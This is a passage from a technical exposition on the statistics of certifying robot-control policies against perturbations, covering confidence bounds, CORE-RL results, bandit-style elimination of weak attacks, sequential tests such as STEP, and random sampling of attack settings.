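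Pass-or-fail scoring also discards the size of the damage. Suppose an episode passes if the return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at least 0.5, and an undisturbed policy always earns 1. One attack lowers every return to 0.6. Another lowers the return to 0 in a tenth of episodes and has no effect in the rest. The first attack lowers the average return by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, but the first never causes a failure, so a search for the attack that causes the most failures would report the second. If the threshold were 0.7, the first attack would cause every episode to fail, and the search would report it instead.

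### CORE-RL: 10,000 episodes per configuration

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (October 2026) applied these intervals to policies that a buyer can query but not inspect. They used three simulated tasks. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run within a speed limit. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a car and a simpler point-shaped robot, respectively, have to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms, two of which (PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian) penalize unsafe behaviour during training.

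An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its task goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. Using both conditions prevents a policy from looking safe merely because it stops early. On SafetyAnt, the policy trained with plain PPO exceeded the safety budget in 97.5% of undisturbed episodes. With random noise added to its observations, it never exceeded the budget, but it failed the task in about 86% of episodes.

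The researchers disturbed the policy's observations, its actions or both. Each noise grid combined three levels for observations with three for actions, and they ran 10,000 episodes at each of the nine configurations. They used Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a bounded perturbation that they call adversarial. For the car, they also varied the physics, the control delay and the course layout, in grids of nine to 15 configurations. They divided δ by the number of configurations in each grid to give the grid an overall confidence of 90%. A configuration passes if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

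Without any disturbance, only the TRPO-Lagrangian policies for SafetyAnt and SafetyPointGoal passed, with upper bounds of 1.0% and 3.3%. The corresponding policy for the car narrowly failed, with a measured rate of 4.60% and an upper bound of 5.10%.

#### How many episodes a 5% limit takes

GS and colleagues list the fewest episodes needed to certify a 5% limit for a single configuration at 90% confidence, given the number of failures.

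| Failures | Episodes needed | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer the measured rate is to the limit, the more episodes it takes to show that the true rate is below it.

GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This would save effort, but the counts in the table hold only if the number of episodes is fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator passes a policy that has no failures in 45 episodes, at most one in 77, or at most two in 105, and adds episodes only if the policy has not yet passed. A policy with a true failure rate just above 5% would then pass almost 18% of the time, which exceeds the stated limit of 10%.

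#### A near miss on SafetyAnt

Under the bounded perturbations, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for SafetyAnt passed at seven of the nine grid points. At one of the other two, where action perturbations were bounded by 0.06 and observation perturbations by 0.03, the measured failure rate was 4.64%, but the policy failed because the upper bound on the true rate was 5.14%, above the 5% limit. Ten thousand episodes were too few to rule out a true rate slightly above the limit.

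If the measured rate stayed at 0.0464, about 19,000 episodes would bring the upper bound down to 0.05. But a new batch of that size would have only about an even chance of passing, because its measured rate could fall above or below 0.0464. The evaluator would need about 45,000 episodes for a 90% chance of passing. Adding 9,000 episodes to the original 10,000 after seeing the near miss would be another unplanned look at the data.

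The car's results show that verdicts become arbitrary this close to the limit. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's measured failure rate ranged from 4.43% to 4.82% across the nine bounded perturbations. Two points passed and seven failed, including the undisturbed one. Differences this small are no larger than chance would produce if all nine true rates were the same, so the passes give no reason to think the policy copes better with some of these perturbations than with others.

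GS and colleagues also summarise each grid by averaging its nine upper bounds. SafetyAnt passes by that measure under the bounded perturbations, with an average of 0.032, even though two of its nine points fail. An attacker would choose the worst point, where the measured failure rate was 6.35%.

The verdict also depends on the safety budget. On the same SafetyAnt grid, the average upper bound was 0.80 with a budget of 25, 0.38 with a budget of 50 and 0.03 with a budget of 100. The policy, trained with a cost limit of 25, therefore passes only under a budget well above that limit.

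#### A reward bound that is too wide to use

For the average reward, GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for SafetyPointGoal earned an average of 21.72 over 10,000 undisturbed episodes, and the lower bound on its expected reward was −278.27, a gap of 299.99. With nine configurations and δ = 0.1, the one-sided margin is B√(ln(90)/20,000), or 0.015B, where B is the reward range used in the calculation, so B must be about 20,000. The margin of about 309.4 on the car's 12-point grids implies the same range.

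With that range, a margin of 1 would take about 900 million episodes per configuration. Maurer and Pontil's bound would shrink the margin from 300 to about 24 if the rewards hardly varied, but nearly all of that 24 comes from the range term, so the lower bound would still be negative. The explicit formula of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas would roughly halve that margin. A tighter range would help more, if the evaluator could justify one from the rules of the task. For example, a range of 100 would give a Hoeffding margin of 1.5 with the same 10,000 episodes.

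The failure-rate bounds don't have this problem, because a pass-or-fail score has a range of 1 on any task. For the same undisturbed policy, the measured failure rate was 2.87% and the upper bound was 3.28%.

#### Whether the certificate covers an attacker

The "adversarial" perturbations in CORE-RL change the policy's observations, its actions or both at every step, with a limit on each component. They don't require access to the policy's weights or gradients. GS and colleagues don't describe searching for the most damaging perturbation, and they say they aim to certify policies under natural deployment noise. The certificate therefore covers the perturbation procedure they ran, at nine pairs of limits, but not an attacker who optimises the perturbation within those limits.

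The results show no effective attack on SafetyPointGoal. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed 2.87% of the time undisturbed and 2.85% of the time under the largest "adversarial" perturbation, while uniform noise at level 0.05 on the observations alone raised its failure rate to 25%. The two perturbation levels may not be comparable, since the random noise is scaled to the range of each observation. Even so, a perturbation that leaves the failure rate unchanged reveals little about what a determined attacker could do. The surgical robot and the block-pushing planner also withstood random noise, but not optimised attacks.

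### Very rare failures

A 5% failure rate is far too high for many uses, and the number of failure-free episodes needed grows in inverse proportion to the limit. For a small limit p and confidence 1 − δ, that number is about ln(1/δ)/p, or about 3/p at 95% confidence. A limit of one failure in 100,000 episodes therefore needs about 300,000 failure-free episodes for a single configuration.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested five simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. The median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about 330,000 randomly chosen episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the roughly 300,000 used to train the policy.

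The researchers made the search more efficient by training a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition. The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, the evaluator draws many starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails.

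| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes to find a failure, guided | Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random | Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five policies. The median speed-up was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The last two columns show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

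Choosing dangerous starts on purpose makes failures look more common than they are, so the estimated failure rate must be corrected. Uesato and colleagues did this with importance sampling, in which a start that the evaluator picks ten times as often as it would normally occur counts for a tenth as much in the average. In their best theoretical design, each start is oversampled in proportion to the square root of its chance of failure, so a start that is 100 times as likely to lead to failure is oversampled ten times as heavily. The estimate is correct on average even when the predictions of failure are poor, provided every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected.

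Poor predictions can still make the estimate misleading when the number of episodes is limited. If the network predicts too low a risk for a dangerous start, the evaluator will seldom run it and will usually underestimate the failure rate. When the evaluator does run such a start and the policy fails, that episode gets a very large weight. The range of the weighted scores can therefore be far greater than 1, so Hoeffding's inequality again gives a wide interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval no longer applies because the weighted scores aren't all 0 or 1.

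The 95% figures in the table come from repeating the estimates and comparing them with reference values computed from 5 million ordinary episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. An evaluator with a new policy wouldn't have such a reference. The method also assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker predecessors. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

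Their evaluator could choose among naturally occurring starting conditions but couldn't alter the policy's observations, so the result estimates how often the policy fails in normal operation. The same sampling could in principle measure a rare failure rate under one fixed attack, but the evaluator would still have to find that attack.

By 2021, Corso, Moss and colleagues had published a survey of methods for finding failures in systems of this kind. CORE-RL cites the survey but still relies on ordinary random episodes. These are practical for a failure-rate limit of 5%, but with nine configurations and 90% confidence, a limit of one failure in 100,000 episodes would require about 450,000 episodes without a failure for each configuration.

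## Dropping weak attacks early

Equal allocation gives each of the 1,000 attacks in the running case 2,120 episodes, even if a few hundred each would show that most of them do far less damage than the strongest ones. An evaluator who drops those weak attacks partway through can reach the same guarantee with fewer episodes.

Statisticians call this task *best-arm identification*. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces K machines with unknown average payouts and has to find the one that pays most on average by pulling their arms. Here each attack configuration is an arm, its strength is the unknown average payout, and each episode is one pull.

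A *fixed-confidence* method runs as many episodes as it needs to meet a given tolerance ε and failure probability δ. A *fixed-budget* method is designed to make a wrong choice unlikely within a given total number of episodes. An evaluator who wants to state ε and δ in advance needs a fixed-confidence method.

### Two planned looks

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attacks are at least 0.4 weaker than the strongest one. The evaluator plans to look at the averages twice, drop the clear losers at the first look, and choose the winner at the second. Each look gets half of δ. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all K averages are within t of their true values at a given look, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, if

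2K exp(−2mt²) ≤ δ/2, or m ≥ ln(4K/δ)/(2t²).

For K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 11.29. The plan is then as follows.

1. Run every attack for 565 episodes, which makes t equal to 0.1.
2. Drop every attack whose average is at least 0.2 below the highest average.
3. Run the remaining attacks until each has 2,258 episodes in total, which makes t equal to 0.05, or ε/2.
4. Report the attack with the highest average.

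The strongest attack survives the first look because its average is less than 0.1 too low and any other attack's is less than 0.1 too high, so no other average can exceed it by 0.2. An attack that is 0.4 weaker is dropped. For example, if the strongest attack has a strength of 0.70 and a weak one has 0.30, their averages are above 0.60 and below 0.40, so they differ by more than 0.2. At the second look, the errors are below ε/2 and the argument for equal allocation applies to the remaining attacks.

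The total is at most

900 × 565 + 100 × 2,258 = 734,300 episodes,

compared with 2.12 million for equal allocation. The evaluator can still conclude that no attack in the search space is more than 0.05 stronger than the highest final average, because every dropped attack is weaker than one that stayed.

The second look adds only 200 ln 2, or about 139, episodes for each attack not dropped early, because splitting δ in two doubles the number inside the logarithm. If the evaluator could drop no attacks at the first look, the total would be 2.26 million episodes, about 6.5% more than with equal allocation.

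The second look still uses K = 1,000, even though only 100 attacks remain, because the final averages include the first 565 episodes, and those episodes determined which attacks survived. An attack that does well by chance early on is more likely to survive and also has a higher final average. The evaluator could instead discard the first batch and judge the 100 survivors on new episodes alone, with K = 100 in the formula. Each survivor would then need 1,798 new episodes instead of 1,693, for a total of 744,800 including the first batch. Discarding the first batch takes fewer episodes only if fewer than 60 attacks survive, and the evaluator has to choose between the two rules before seeing any results.

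### When the gaps are unknown

The *gap* Δ of an attack is how much weaker it is than the strongest attack in the search space. To be sure of dropping an attack with gap Δ, the evaluator needs errors below Δ/4, which takes (8/Δ²) ln(4K/δ) episodes. The 565 episodes in the example are enough for a gap of 0.4, but the evaluator usually doesn't know the gap beforehand.

Planning more looks solves this problem. With J looks, each gets δ/J, and the logarithm becomes ln(2KJ/δ). Because J multiplies K, ten looks at 1,000 attacks need as many episodes per surviving attack as one look at 10,000 attacks. An evaluator might plan seven looks, at 40, 79, 157, 314, 628, 1,255 and 2,509 episodes per attack, and drop attacks at each one. The table compares this schedule with a two-look plan whose first look is timed for the true gap.

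| Gap of the 900 weak attacks | Two looks, well timed | Seven looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 353,600 | 392,200 |
| 0.4 | 734,300 | 816,100 |
| 0.3 | 1,129,400 | 1,380,400 |
| No attack can be dropped | 2,258,000 | 2,509,000 |

The guarantee supports these totals, but the evaluator usually needs fewer episodes. Errors are seldom as large as the bound allows, so at 565 episodes the evaluator will drop an attack with a gap of only 0.25 about 95% of the time.

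*Successive elimination* takes this idea to its limit, with a look after every round of episodes. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, run each surviving arm once per round and drop any arm whose average trails the leader's by at least twice the current margin. The margin shrinks as the rounds go on. The original version continues until one arm is left, and with probability at least 1 − δ its total cost is of order

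Σ ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ², summed over every arm except the best.

This sum becomes very large when two attacks are almost equally strong, although it hardly matters which of them the evaluator reports. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore give a version with a tolerance ε, which also stops once each surviving attack has had enough episodes to measure its strength to within about ε. Attacks with gaps Δ above ε then need about 1/Δ² episodes each, and the others need about 1/ε² each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

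In the example, 900/0.4² + 100/0.1² comes to 15,625, compared with 100,000 if all 1,000 attacks were close to the best. That is a 6.4-fold saving, but the two-look plan achieves only 2.9-fold. Most of the difference comes from the constants, because dropping an attack requires errors below Δ/4 while the final choice requires only ε/2. As a result, the 900 weak attacks still use 69% of the episodes.

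Dropping an attack early saves its remaining evaluation episodes, but not the work of creating it. Andam and colleagues had to train each of their 2,328 attackers before testing it, so an elimination rule of this form would not have shortened the training.

### Checking an ordinary interval repeatedly

As in the CORE-RL example, an evaluator who checks an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly and acts on the first clear result will be wrong more often than the stated error probability. When the interval is for an average over many episodes, the chance that a 95% interval misses the true average at least once rises from 5% with one check to about 8% with two equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

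If checking continues indefinitely, the interval is certain to miss the true value at some point. Its width shrinks like 1/√m, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the average's largest deviations from the true value shrink slightly more slowly, like √(ln ln m/m), so one eventually exceeds the interval. This takes longer with Hoeffding's interval, which is wider than the usual approximation, but it still happens. The University of Washington lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* describe the same failure in A/B testing, where companies compare two versions of a web page. If they monitor the results continuously using ordinary tests, they eventually get a false finding.

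In an attack search, an unlucky run of early episodes can make the evaluator drop the strongest attack. The evaluator would then run no more episodes with that attack, so it could not correct the mistake.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator can check it at any time, stop for any reason, and continue later. One way to build it is to give each check its own share of δ, with shares that add up to δ however long the search lasts. The amounts 6δ/(π²m²), for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, have that property. Dividing each among K attacks gives the margin

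√(ln(π²Km²/(3δ))/(2m)).

For 1,000 attacks, this margin reaches 0.1 after 1,270 episodes and 0.05 after 5,677, while the two-look plan needs 565 and 2,258. With 900 weak attacks at a gap of 0.4, checking after every episode would take up to 1.71 million episodes, fewer than equal allocation but more than twice as many as two looks. If no attack could be dropped, it would take 5.68 million.

The betting method from the previous section gives narrower confidence sequences when scores vary little. It also doesn't require dividing δ among the checks, because the bound on the imaginary gambler's winnings covers the whole game.

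### Removing the logarithm of K

Equal allocation needs on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) episodes because the union bound requires all K averages to be accurate. Even-Dar and colleagues showed that fewer are enough. Their *median elimination* is a fixed-confidence method that works in rounds, each with its own tolerance and failure probability.

1. Start with a tolerance a = ε/4 and a failure probability b = δ/2.
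2. Run each surviving attack for (4/a²) ln(3/b) new episodes.
3. Drop the attacks whose averages are below the median.
4. Multiply a by 3/4, halve b, and repeat until one attack is left.

In each round, the strength of the best surviving attack falls by at most a, except with probability b. Over all rounds, the values of a sum to at most ε and the values of b sum to at most δ.

The strongest attack only has to finish in the top half of a round to survive it. A round can go wrong only if the strongest attack's average is more than a/2 too low, or if at least half of the attacks are much weaker and still overtake it. The first event has probability at most b/3. Each much weaker attack also has at most a b/3 chance of overtaking, so on average at most a fraction b/3 of them do. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this fraction reaches one half is at most 2b/3. These bounds don't depend on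 K, so the number of episodes per attack in the first round doesn't either.

Later rounds need more episodes per attack because a and b are smaller, but they have fewer attacks. The factor 1/a² grows by 16/9 from one round to the next while the number of attacks halves, so the cost of a round shrinks by roughly a factor of 8/9, apart from the slowly growing logarithm. The sum over all rounds is of order

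(K/ε²) ln(1/δ).

This formula is better than the one for equal allocation, but its leading constant is huge. In the running case, the first round has a tolerance of 0.025 and needs 30,640 episodes per attack. For 1,000 attacks, that round alone uses over 14 times as many episodes as equal allocation uses in total. All ten rounds together take about 289 million episodes, compared with 2.12 million. The proof needs only half the episodes that the published procedure specifies, but 144 million is still far too many. With the published constants, median elimination would use fewer episodes than equal allocation only if K exceeded about 10^1290. Its value is theoretical, because it shows that the ln K factor can be avoided even with many attacks.

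### Why K itself remains

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that in the worst case, any method that meets the guarantee needs an expected number of episodes at least on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ). This lower bound matches the upper bound above up to a constant factor.

This is because any attack on the list could be the strongest, and episodes under one attack give no information about another. A calculation for the running case shows how this leads to both the K and the ln(1/δ). It uses an inequality from *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) that relates the number of episodes to how much a method's answers can differ between two situations.

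Suppose that each of 1,000 attacks makes the policy fail in half of its episodes. Any answer is then correct, and the average attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reported. If one attack's failure rate were instead just above 0.6, that attack would be the only correct answer, and the evaluator would have to report it with probability 0.95. The two situations differ only in the episodes run under that attack. Each of those episodes provides about 0.0204 units of evidence to distinguish them, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between failure rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Moving the probability of reporting the attack from 0.001 to 0.95 takes at least 2.98 units, which is close to ln(1/δ), so the attack needs at least 146 episodes on average. Since any of the 1,000 attacks could have been the one with the higher failure rate, the evaluator has to run about that many episodes for each, or 146,000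 in all.

Equal allocation uses 14.5 times as many episodes. A factor of about 3.5 comes from the logarithm, because ln(2K/δ) is 10.6 while ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Most of the rest comes from requiring every error to be below ε/2. A better fixed-confidence method could save some of the extra episodes, but choosing the next attack more cleverly cannot reduce the total below 146,000 in this case.

The lower bound assumes that the attacks are unrelated. If the evaluator could justify an assumption linking them, such as that strength changes only slightly between neighbouring perturbation sizes, episodes under one attack would count as evidence about others. The bound also describes the worst case, in which all the attacks are about equally strong. Large gaps in strength reduce the number of episodes needed, as in the two-look example.

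### Successive halving for a fixed budget

Often the evaluator has a fixed amount of time on a robot or a computer. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduces *successive halving* for such fixed budgets. The paper also gives a separate algorithm for fixed confidence.

Successive halving divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds, rounded up. In each round, the evaluator splits that round's share equally among the surviving attacks, then drops the weaker half. With 1,000 attacks and a budget of 734,000 episodes, there are ten rounds of 73,400. Every attack gets 73 episodes in the first round, the strongest 500 get another 146 each, and the strongest 250 get another 293. The last two attacks get over 73,000 episodes each in total. The two-look plan uses almost the same total budget but gives every attack between 565 and 2,258 episodes.

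Early rounds can be short, as in median elimination, because the strongest attack only has to stay in the top half. Suppose its strength is 0.60 and all the others have 0.49. After 73 episodes per attack, the evaluator would drop the strongest one about 3% of the time. In this case, every gap is below the two-look plan's 0.2 threshold, so that plan couldn't drop any attacks at its first look and would need three times the budget.

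But the evaluator can compute that 3% only because the example states the true strengths. The chance of an error in successive halving depends on the gaps, which are unknown in a real evaluation. *Hyperband* (2016), which uses successive halving to tune machine-learning systems, gives the budget that is enough to find the best arm as roughly

ln(1/δ) ln(K) (1/Δ₂² + Σ 1/Δᵢ²),

where Δ₂ is the gap of the runner-up and the sum covers every arm but the best. The formula omits further logarithmic factors. An evaluator who doesn't know the gaps can't tell whether a budget of 734,000 satisfies it. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) suggests starting with a small budget and doubling it repeatedly, which uses at most twice the budget that was needed. That works for tuning, where the user can stop once the result is good enough. An evaluator of attacks has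 no such signal, because a search that missed the strongest attack looks just like one that found it.

The same paper proves that successive halving also works when an arm's results are successive values from a training run instead of independent draws. An evaluator could therefore use it to drop poor attackers during training, saving training compute that other elimination rules don't save. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply there because an attacker's strength changes as it trains. An attacker that was dropped because it learned slowly might have become the strongest.

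For two arms, *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification* found that the fixed-budget problem can need fewer episodes than the fixed-confidence problem. An evaluator who has to report a δ can use successive halving to find a promising attack and then measure that attack separately. This supports a claim about the attack's strength but not about the rest of the search space.

### Sequential tests on robots

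Robotics researchers have begun to compare policies with sequential tests, which have greatly reduced the number of trials needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, called STEP, for deciding which of two success rates is higher. The rates can come from different policies or from one policy under different conditions, so STEP could also compare two attacks on the same policy.

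The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an error probability, say 500 and 0.05. STEP lets the error probability accumulate evenly, here by 0.0001 per trial. For each number of trials, an optimisation program checks every possible pair of success counts and marks as many as it can as stopping points without exceeding the error allowed by that point. The program finishes before the first trial, so the evaluator then only has to look up the current counts to see whether to stop.

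Raising the maximum number of trials hardly delays an easy decision. On a towel-folding task, one version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per version with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500. In simulations, repeating a standard fixed-size test after every trial pushed its false-positive rate above the 5% limit.

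The hardest test compared two policies on three simulated tasks, with an overall error probability of 0.03.

| Task | Success rates | Trials per policy, STEP | Trials per policy, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 36 | 500 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 131 | 500 |
| Stack cube | 0% and 3% | 225 | 500 |
| Total | | 392 | 1,500 |

Two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578 trials per policy, and STEP saves about 30% compared with them. This is a fairer measure of STEP's merit than its 74% saving over the fixed plan, because 500 trials was bound to be too many for the spoon task.

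Close comparisons still require many trials. On a physical robot, one policy placed a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials with few distracting objects and in 59% with more. No method could establish whether the difference was real, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that doing so would take at most about 500 trials.

STEP accepts only pass-or-fail scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential comparison to any score with a known range. Their test, N-SCORE, uses the same betting principle as the intervals in the previous section. It starts with X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

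X ← X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)),

where the stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. The test declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/δ. With a stake of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, eight pairs in which the new policy scores 1 and the old one scores 0 are enough to decide.

The finer scores mattered more than the choice of test. On five simulated manipulation tasks with a fixed plan of 2,000 trials, STEP used 1,280 trials with pass-or-fail scores, while N-SCORE used 598 when the score was the share of subtasks completed. On five hardware tasks with a plan of 500, STEP used 376, N-SCORE used 286, and the older betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas used 260. An evaluator of attacks could similarly reduce the number of trials by scoring partial progress, provided the claim is about lost progress.

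Another experiment compared policies from different learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, with up to 1,000 episodes per policy and task. For PPO and DDPG, N-SCORE reached a decision on every task using 894 of the 14,000 available episodes. For SAC and TD3 it used 2,758, including 2,000 on a single task where both policies earned the maximum reward every time. The test has no tolerance within which it treats two policies as equal, so it ran to the episode limit on that task. A search for a near-optimal attack avoids this by stopping once the effect of each remaining attack is known to within ε/2.

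With more than two options, the evaluator also has to divide the error probability among the comparisons. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks a set of policies, which requires 190 pairwise comparisons for 20 policies. It gives each comparison a share of the error probability, and when it settles one, it redistributes that share among the undecided comparisons. It also directs new trials to the comparisons with the largest shares. On four robot policies, it needed about half as many trials as a sequential test that divides the error probability equally and never reallocates it.

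The advantage was smaller in simulations with more policies. With up to 5,000 trials per policy, AnyRank saved 8% of trials for five policies, 37% for ten and about 10% for 15 or 20. In the larger simulations, a few pairs of policies with nearly equal success rates used most of the trials under either method. Finding the strongest attack is easier than ranking them all, because the evaluator never has to order the weak ones.

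AnyRank can also use a prior guess about the results, for instance from a simulator, to decide which comparisons to settle first. The error guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong. In one test, using a guess that was almost unrelated to the real results left the number of trials about the same. On a towel-folding task, using a guess that correlated strongly with the real results (r = 0.89) only reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

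## Attacks that are never tried

Equal allocation and the elimination rules both run every attack in the search space at least a few times. This is impossible when the space holds millions of attacks, or when a setting can take any real value. The evaluator then tries only some of the attacks, so the coverage gap is no longer zero. To draw any conclusion about the untried attacks, the evaluator can make a weaker claim, assume that similar attacks do similar damage, or train an attacker to find damaging perturbations.

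### One strong attack among 1,000

Suppose a search space has 1,000 attacks. The evaluator runs 900 of them for a million episodes each and finds that each one makes the policy fail in 10% of episodes. The other 100 may be just as weak, in which case the coverage gap is 0, or one of them may make the policy fail in 90% of episodes, in which case the gap is 0.8. The evaluator never ran that attack, so the results have the same distribution in both cases. Any formula that computes a bound on the gap from these results will therefore give a bound below 0.8 equally often in both cases. If it does so at least 95% of the time when the gap is 0, it is wrong at least 95% of the time when the gap is 0.8. Since an attack can't make the policy fail in more than 100% of episodes, the smallest bound that always holds is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

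Choosing the 900 attacks at random gives a 90% chance of including the strong one. For a 95% chance, the evaluator has to try 950 attacks out of 1,000, or 950,000 out of a million. This is consistent with the lower bound that grows in proportion to K.

Spreading the episodes thinly works far better here. Running ten episodes for each of the 1,000 attacks, or 10,000 in all, would give the strong attack the highest failure count at least 97% of the time. Ten per attack is enough only because the strong attack's failure rate is so much higher than the others'. The evaluator also still has to run every attack.

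### Drawing attacks at random

If the evaluator can't run every attack, random draws can still find one of the stronger ones. Let α be a share of the search space, such as the strongest 5%. A random draw misses that share with probability 1 − α, so the formula for failure-free episodes also gives the number of independent draws needed to hit it with probability 1 − δ:

n = ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − α)),

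rounded up. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 draws to hit the strongest 5% and 2,995 to hit the strongest 0.1%. The number of attacks in the space doesn't appear in the formula, so it also works for an infinite space.

The result comes from control engineering, where finding the worst case of an uncertain system is often NP-hard. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived it as an explicit bound on the number of samples in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997), and Khargonekar and Tikku derived it independently. This bound is much smaller than the older Chernoff bound, which requires 738 draws for the harder task of estimating, to within 5 percentage points, what share of attacks exceeds a given strength.

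These counts assume that the evaluator can measure each attack's strength exactly. With a limited number of episodes, the evaluator can split δ equally between the chance of missing the top share and estimation error. In the running case, drawing at least one of the strongest 5% of attacks with probability 0.975 takes 72 draws. The equal-allocation formula with K = 72 and δ = 0.025 then gives 1,732 episodes per attack.

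| Share to hit | Draws, exact strengths | Draws, half of δ | Episodes per draw | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 5% | 59 | 72 | 1,732 | 124,704 |
| Strongest 1% | 299 | 368 | 2,059 | 757,712 |
| Strongest 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 2,519 | 9,290,072 |

About 125,000 episodes are therefore enough to ensure, with probability at least 0.95, that no more than 5% of the attacks in the space are more than 0.1 stronger than the one reported. This holds whether the space contains a thousand attacks or a billion. Trying every attack would take 2.12 million episodes for 1,000 attacks and 3.5 billion for a million.

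Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan (2017), in *PAC Identification of a Bandit Arm Relative to a Reward Quantile*, studied the same claim for slot machines. They look for an arm whose average payout is within a tolerance of the m-th highest among n arms, and the number of pulls they need depends on n/m instead of n. For the best 5% of arms, n/m is 20 however many arms there are. They also proved a lower bound that matches their method up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method can improve on it by more than that factor in the worst case. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2018) extends the problem to finding k arms in the top fraction ρ, where the number of pulls depends on k/ρ instead of n. This version applies when an evaluator wants several strong attacks, perhaps to train a better policy against them.

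Andam and colleagues took policies trained against a PA-AD attacker and attacked them with Robust SARSA, using either all 432 settings in a grid or 7, 14, 28 or 56 random draws from the same ranges. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid did, but they came closer with more draws. That is roughly what the formula predicts. If the draws came from the grid itself, 56 of them would include one of the strongest 5% of settings about 94% of the time, but the single strongest only 13% of the time.

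### What the strongest 5% leaves out

An attack in the strongest 5% can still be far weaker than the strongest one. In the example with one strong attack among 1,000, the evaluator's 72 draws miss it 93% of the time, and when they do, the reported attack has strength 0.1. The guarantee still holds, because the attack of strength 0.9 makes up only 0.1% of the space. A share that small might not matter if the disturbance came from random sensor noise, but an attacker who knows about the strong attack will use it every time.

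Bai, Tempo and Fu make this point about their own method in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, and their numerical example illustrates it. A control system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and it is stable if every root of a certain polynomial has a negative real part. The largest real part corresponds to attack strength. They drew 4,603 parameter settings, enough to include at least one of the worst 0.1% with 99% confidence. The largest real part they found was −0.0000042, so every sampled system was stable. But they had already noted that the polynomial's constant term is zero when the first parameter is 0.01, which means the polynomial has a root at zero and the system isn't stable. Random draws have essentially no chance of landing on exactly 0.01, so more of them wouldn't help.

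The "strongest 5%" also depends on how the evaluator draws attacks. Bai and colleagues point out that the share of bad settings can range from 0%, if the distribution never selects one, to 100%, if it selects nothing else. Padding a list of attacks causes the same problem less obviously. If an evaluator doubles the list by adding harmless attacks, the strongest 10% of the old list becomes the strongest 5% of the new one, although the policy hasn't changed.

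The choice of scale for a single setting can matter just as much. Suppose a learned attacker's learning rate can be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.01, but only rates below 0.0001 produce a strong attack. If the evaluator draws rates uniformly, strong attacks make up 0.9% of the space, and 59 draws have a 41% chance of including at least one. If the evaluator draws the exponent uniformly, strong attacks make up a third of the space, and 59 draws are practically certain to include one. Both evaluators can truthfully claim 95% confidence that they tried an attack from the strongest 5% of the space as they sampled it.

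Results that average over the strongest attackers also depend on which attackers were tried. Andam and colleagues report a policy's average return under the strongest share α of the attackers they tried, for α from 1% to 10%. On the two-legged walker, their defence does better than the rival defence SA-Reg when α is at most 2%, and worse when it is larger. A different grid of attackers could change the α at which this ranking switches.

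### Grids of similar attacks

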